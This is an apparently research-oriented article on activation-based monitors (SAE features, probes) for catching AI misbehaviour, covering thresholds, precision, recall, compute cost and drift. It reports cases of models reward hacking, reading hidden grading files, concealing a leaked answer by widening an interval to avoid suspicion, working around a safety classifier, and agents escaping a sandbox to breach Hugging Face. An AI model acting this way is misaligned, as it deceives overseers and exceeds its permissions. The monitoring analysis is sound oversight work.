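The clustering step is essential for filtering out harmless matches, because a deception feature should fire on a novel about a con artist. But it can also discard real cases. If 500 flagged transcripts involve reading about fraud and the model commits fraud in one of them, removing the cluster removes that one too. Claude could also miss real cases if it judges the transcripts mainly by their text. Cases that only the activations reveal, which are the main reason for reading activations, would then look harmless.

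The threshold also works well only if the behaviour is rare in the calibration set, and reward hacking isn't always rare. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three agent benchmarks. The paper's definition seems broad, since its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a memorised solution. But if half the transcripts in a calibration set contained reward hacking, and the feature were higher in all of these than in the harmless ones, the top 1% of the set would consist entirely of reward hacking, and a threshold at the 99th percentile would catch only 2% of it. A developer should therefore remove known misbehaviour from the calibration set, or at least check a sample of the set by hand.

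### What the monitor found

Anthropic describes three flagged episodes and says there were many more. In the first, the model searched the filesystem for files about how its task would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In the second, the model had to complete a task in a web browser, concluded that its tools were inadequate, and used the computer's application finder to run shell commands. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active as it planned and did this.

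A simpler program could probably have flagged both episodes by checking for commands that search for grading files or open a shell. The third episode would have been harder to find that way. The model had to delete some files as part of a code change, but a bug in the training task had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. This was a valid solution, and a program that checked only the result would have recorded a success. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing fired while the model considered emptying the files. Anthropic is concerned that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction, when it internally represents doing so as wrong, could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere. The flag can still be useful if the model did nothing wrong, because it points to a bug in the task.

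Anthropic also used features to examine transcripts of earlier versions of the model from internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. In one session, the model had been told not to read certain database records containing the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once it had the answer. The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion, while features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active.

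The order of these events suggests that the leak was accidental and the concealment deliberate, which would matter to anyone deciding how to respond. A language model reading the text could also have detected the concealment, because the monitored model had written that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features mainly add weak evidence about the search, since a feature can be inactive for reasons unrelated to the model's intentions.

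In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting in a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting at launch. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violation fired as it wrote this, although the text didn't mention concealment. But according to the activation verbalizer, the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. If so, the features correctly indicated that the model was getting around a check, but their firing didn't mean the model thought this was wrong. The classifier also blocked the second attempt, and the model then wrote a clean script.

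These examples are good evidence that features can lead researchers to real problems, but not of how often they do. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts it scored, what share of the flags survived the filtering, or the monitor's recall and false-positive rate. It also doesn't compare the monitor with a language model reading the same transcripts. The SAE has at least one known gap, since it had no feature for being graded in a case where the verbalizer repeatedly referred to a grader.

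### How many flags are real

The usefulness of a threshold at the 99th percentile depends mostly on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a developer runs one feature over a million transcripts, of which 100 contain misbehaviour, and the feature catches 90% of these. If the calibration set is harmless and resembles the other transcripts, the feature flags 1% of those too:

| | Transcripts | Flagged |
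|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. If half of the transcripts contained misbehaviour, which is Goodfire's lowest figure for reward hacking, the same feature's precision would be 98.9%. A developer can therefore act almost immediately on a flag for a common behaviour, but needs several more checks before acting on one for a rare behaviour.

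Watching more features makes the problem worse. If n features fire independently on harmless transcripts and each has its own threshold at the 99th percentile, the share of harmless transcripts that at least one of them flags is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Features watched | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

Fifty features that each flag 1% of harmless transcripts would together flag 39.5% of them if the features were independent, 1% if they all flagged the same transcripts, and 50% if no two flagged the same one. Real features aren't independent. Features for deception, manipulation and concealment probably overlap a lot, so the true figure should be lower than 39.5%, but the developer has to measure it.

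One way to reduce these false alarms is to raise every threshold. For fifty independent features to flag only 1% of harmless transcripts in total, each threshold would have to be at about the 99.98th percentile. In a calibration set of 10,000 transcripts, only about two would exceed each threshold, far too few to estimate it accurately.

A better solution is to calibrate the features together. The developer scores each transcript by its most extreme percentile on any of the fifty features, then sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of harmless transcripts exceed. This requires just one threshold and automatically accounts for the overlap. It works best with separate sets of transcripts for calculating the percentiles and choosing the threshold, since otherwise the false-positive rate may look lower than it is.

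Later steps have to remove most of the remaining false alarms. Suppose a language model reads the 10,089 flagged transcripts from the first example, keeps 90% of the real cases and rejects 99% of the false alarms. That leaves 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms, so 45% of the transcripts that reach a person are real cases. Overall recall falls from 90% to 81%. This calculation is optimistic if the language model tends to miss the same cases as the feature, or rejects real cases whose text looks innocent.

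### Measuring what the monitor misses

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because people can read a sample of the flagged transcripts. Recall is much harder. In the example, the feature missed ten bad transcripts among the roughly 990,000 it didn't flag. Someone who read 1,000 of these at random would have only a 1% chance of finding one. If they found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts, or nearly 3,000, were bad.

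Developers need to test the monitor on known cases of misbehaviour. If it catches 90 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on cases of this kind is about 83% to 94%. This range does not apply to other kinds of misbehaviour, and staged examples may also be easier to detect than real ones.

A developer could get more realistic examples with the method from Anthropic's study of destructive actions. The researchers found real transcripts in which the model had deleted files or overwritten a colleague's work without permission. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and had the model continue it many times. A developer could label such continuations and use them to test a monitor. The harmless ones would make an unusually fair comparison because they share a task, files and instructions with the destructive ones.

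The same study looked for warning signs by comparing the steps just before a destructive command with those just before the model stopped to think in otherwise similar transcripts. It used vectors for emotions and personality traits, built from contrasting texts, rather than SAE features. On average, positive emotions such as "peaceful" were more active before destructive commands, while negative emotions and traits such as "cautious" were less active. Steering the model towards positive emotions also made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, so the relationship doesn't seem to be a coincidence.

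A developer guessing which signals to watch would probably have wrongly chosen distress or anger. However, the results are differences between averages, with no estimate of how well the vectors would separate individual transcripts. They also come from an earlier version of the model that was more prone to these actions.

Developers can estimate a monitor's false alarms by running it on ordinary use, where the behaviour should hardly ever occur. Anthropic did this with the verbalizer's measure of evaluation awareness. In 465 Claude Code transcripts, the measure flagged unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. In Anthropic's simulated audits, where the model was in fact being tested, 7.6% of turns showed awareness in some form, mostly unspoken. The low rate in ordinary use is reassuring, though Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in higher-stakes deployments.

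### What it costs to run

Calculating one feature's pre-activation from an activation with D entries takes about 2D arithmetic operations, so running a full encoder with F features takes about 2DF. With D = 4,096 and F = 65,536, that is about 0.54 billion operations per token. A language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with eight billion parameters takes about 16 billion.

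| Calculation on each token | Billions of operations | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ReLU features | 0.00016 | 0.001% |
| Full encoder at one layer | 0.54 | 3.4% |
| Full encoders at 32 layers | 17.2 | 107% |

Watching a few chosen features therefore adds almost no computation, while decomposing every layer of such a model would more than double it. The low figure in the first row applies only to features with fixed thresholds, not TopK. In deeper models, the encoder takes a smaller share of the total computation if the ratio of F to D stays the same, because the monitor still reads only one layer.

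Storage can be a bigger burden. At two bytes per number, one activation of 4,096 entries takes about 8 kilobytes. Keeping one layer's activations for a million trajectories of 10,000 tokens would take about 82 terabytes. Keeping only the active features, at 100 per token and six bytes for each feature's index and value, would take about 6 terabytes. Keeping only the maximum value of each of fifty features per trajectory would take 100 megabytes.

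A developer that stores only the maxima can't check a new feature on old trajectories or see what happened just before a flag. A sensible compromise might be to store the maxima and the text for every trajectory, and the active features for the flagged ones. If the developer also keeps the exact model version, it can run the stored text through the model again to recompute any activations an investigation needs.

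The language model that reviews flagged trajectories is likely to use the most computation of any part of the monitor. If it is as large as the monitored model, reading a trajectory takes about as much computation as the original run. Reviewing 1% of trajectories would then add about 1% to the total, but if fifty independent features each flagged 1%, reviewing all the flagged trajectories would add about 40%. Flagging fewer trajectories can therefore save far more computation than using a more efficient encoder.

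In deployment, delay matters as well as total computation. A monitor can finish after the model writes its next token, and an agent's monitor only has to finish before a tool call takes effect, which gives it more time on long steps. The podcast Latent Space, which interviewed two Goodfire employees, describes the company's probes as lightweight and adding almost no delay. This is plausible because a probe needs so little computation.

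Extracting activations from a very large model is a harder engineering problem. Companies run such models on specialised servers built to return text as quickly as possible, and often split the model across many chips. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model and mentions complications besides size, such as mixture-of-experts layers, long chains of reasoning and tool calls.

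### Monitors that companies run

OpenAI uses activation probes as the first of several monitoring layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Reviewer models then examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

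This arrangement accounts for base rates by running the least resource-intensive check on everything and the more intensive ones on less. It resembles Anthropic's pipeline, except that it uses probes in the first stage and can alert people during a run.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards because of this incident, so success on the replay was to be expected. Better evidence comes from September, when a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

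Neither case shows how much the probes contributed, since the reviewer models might have caught both incidents without them. A flag after 15 minutes is also too late to prevent the first unauthorised connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it is less certain of a model's alignment then. The company also monitors most internal and external uses of these models.

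Goodfire's reward-hacking monitor uses probes too, not SAE features. Its researchers recorded activations on simple synthetic examples of code and calculated the difference between two averages:

w = average activation with reward hacking − average activation without it

The researchers checked what the direction w represents by looking for the internet text that activated it most. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

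These passages suggest that the direction represents something like gaming a measure, not just a style of code. But they also mean it can fire when a model only reads about cheating. Anthropic had to remove such false alarms from its own pipeline, and anyone monitoring agents that browse the web would have to do the same.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that a language model reading the chain of thought misses, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so independent confirmation would be useful. If reward hacking occurs in more than half of attempts, stopping every flagged run would stop most of training. Goodfire also suggests using the flags to find broken environments and impossible tasks, which seems more practical. Anthropic's third episode, in which the deletion tool was missing, is an example of a problem this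 could find.

Companies can use the same techniques for problems other than misbehaviour. The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses Goodfire's technology in production to detect personal data in several languages. Web Directions' *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a summary of an interview with the same two Goodfire staff, describes this as classification of individual tokens. Token-level results let a program mask a name or an address and leave the rest of the message alone. Personal data is much easier to define than deception, and a developer can generate many labelled examples, so success at this task is weak evidence that the same method would detect an agent hiding its intentions.

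In the same interview, the Goodfire staff say that SAEs do worse than probes on raw activations in some detection tasks. This agrees with the published comparisons, in which features rarely did better than a good probe for a known concept. Anthropic's choice of features makes more sense for a training monitor that has to look for many things at once, including some that researchers only think of after reading the first transcripts, because researchers can add a new feature without collecting labelled examples.

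### When the model changes

A model changes during training, but the dictionary stays the same until someone retrains it. Suppose an alarm requires a feature value of 4.5, and the feature usually reaches 5 when the behaviour occurs. If further training rotates the model's direction for the concept until its cosine similarity with the old encoder row is 0.8, the feature will usually reach only 4, even though the model represents the concept as strongly as before. The monitor will then miss the typical case.

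The false alarm rate can change as well. If the maxima from harmless transcripts follow a bell curve and training shifts them all up by half a standard deviation, a threshold at the old 99th percentile will flag 3.4% of harmless transcripts instead of 1%. The developer can correct this by recalculating the threshold with transcripts from the new version.

Recalibration can hide a real deterioration in the model's behaviour. If the developer recalibrates on a random sample of each checkpoint's transcripts, the monitor will always flag about 1% of them, however badly the model behaves. To follow a behaviour over time, the developer also has to keep an old threshold and record how many transcripts exceed it at each checkpoint.

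Such an increase could come from changes in the activations or in the text. Let A be the old checkpoint and B the new one, and let r(B, T_A) be the share of A's transcripts that a fixed threshold flags when B reads them. The total change is:

r(B, T_B) − r(A, T_A) = [r(B, T_A) − r(A, T_A)] + [r(B, T_B) − r(B, T_A)]

Suppose the threshold flags 1% of A's transcripts when A reads them, 2.5% of the same transcripts when B reads them, and 4% of B's own transcripts when B reads them. Half of the three-percentage-point increase appears on text that hasn't changed. The dictionary might no longer fit, or the new checkpoint might really interpret the same situations differently. The other half comes from differences in what the two checkpoints write. A person should read some of the newly flagged transcripts from each half before drawing conclusions.

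In 2025, OpenAI researchers used SAE features to compare versions of GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on incorrect answers in narrow subjects, which made it misbehave in unrelated ones too, and looked for features that had become more active. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, responded to text in the voice of morally questionable characters, and steering with it could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. Comparing averages over many responses is easier than judging one transcript, because averaging can reveal a small but consistent rise in a feature's activation that is undetectable in any single response.

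Anthropic had less success explaining how post-training had changed Mythos Preview. Its researchers took transcripts with misaligned actions, cut them off just before the action, and had both the pretrained model and the final version continue them. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user had asked became more common after post-training, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. The researchers tried to explain these changes using features, but the effect of steering with a given feature often changed during post-training, and they couldn't find a clear relationship between these effects and changes in the features' activity.

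A simple text search worked better in some cases. The researchers searched the training data for phrases or commands typical of an unwanted behaviour and found examples that had directly reinforced it. So even when features detect a change, the training data may be a better place to look for the cause.

A feature's role in the model can change during training even if it still fires on the same texts. A developer who checks only when it fires might wrongly conclude that it still means the same thing. This matters particularly for features that can either promote or suppress a forbidden action. After a major round of training, the developer should retest both when the feature fires and what it does.

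A monitor can also become less accurate when the model stays the same but its users or tasks change, as Tillman and Mossing found with new languages. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested six types of detector for unfaithful reasoning on about 15,000 chains of thought from eight models. All the existing detectors lost at least 0.15 in AUROC when the subject, model or language changed. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48 on other languages, which is no better than guessing.

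The researchers had expected changes like these to be the main reason a detector gave different verdicts on equivalent texts, but over 80% of the disagreement came from random seeds. Combining four seeds of an ordinary detector worked nearly as well as their own method, which was designed to withstand such changes and gave no verdict in 51% of cases. The work is a preprint and doesn't test SAE features, so its exact figures may not carry over. But averaging several versions of a monitor takes little effort when each uses only a few features or a small probe.

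Taken together, these problems suggest a routine for every checkpoint that the developer intends to monitor:

1. Measure the dictionary's reconstruction error on the new checkpoint's transcripts, and retrain or fine-tune it if the error has risen much.
2. Have the new checkpoint read a fixed set of known bad cases, and count how many the monitor still catches.
3. Reset the alarm threshold with recent harmless transcripts, but keep the old threshold for tracking changes.
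4. Add newly confirmed cases to the test set, and keep them out of the data used to choose features.

The second step is limited because the old cases contain text the new checkpoint might never write. Resampling from just before the action, as Anthropic did, would show whether the monitor also works on the new checkpoint's own behaviour.

After retraining a dictionary and choosing its features again, the developer should run the old and new monitors side by side for a while. The developer can retrain plain probes from the same labelled examples in much less time.

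### Using the scores in training

Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that its monitor found during Mythos Preview's training, but it never used feature activations directly as a training signal. Developers generally keep monitor scores out of the reward because a model trained to lower a score may learn to misbehave without triggering the monitor.

Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that Goodfire published a method in November 2026 that uses probe signals as part of the reward. In one experiment, models solved mathematics puzzles with access to a file of answers they had been told not to open. With ordinary training, they learned to look at the answers almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to penalise this, and says its technique sharply reduces cheating.

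The experiments used models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the probes more accurate, but larger models might also find more ways to cheat without activating the probes. In this experiment, researchers can check whether the cheating has stopped because it is easy to verify independently whether a model opened a file. There may be no such check for deception, and a developer who used the probe in the reward would need a second monitor that was not used in training.
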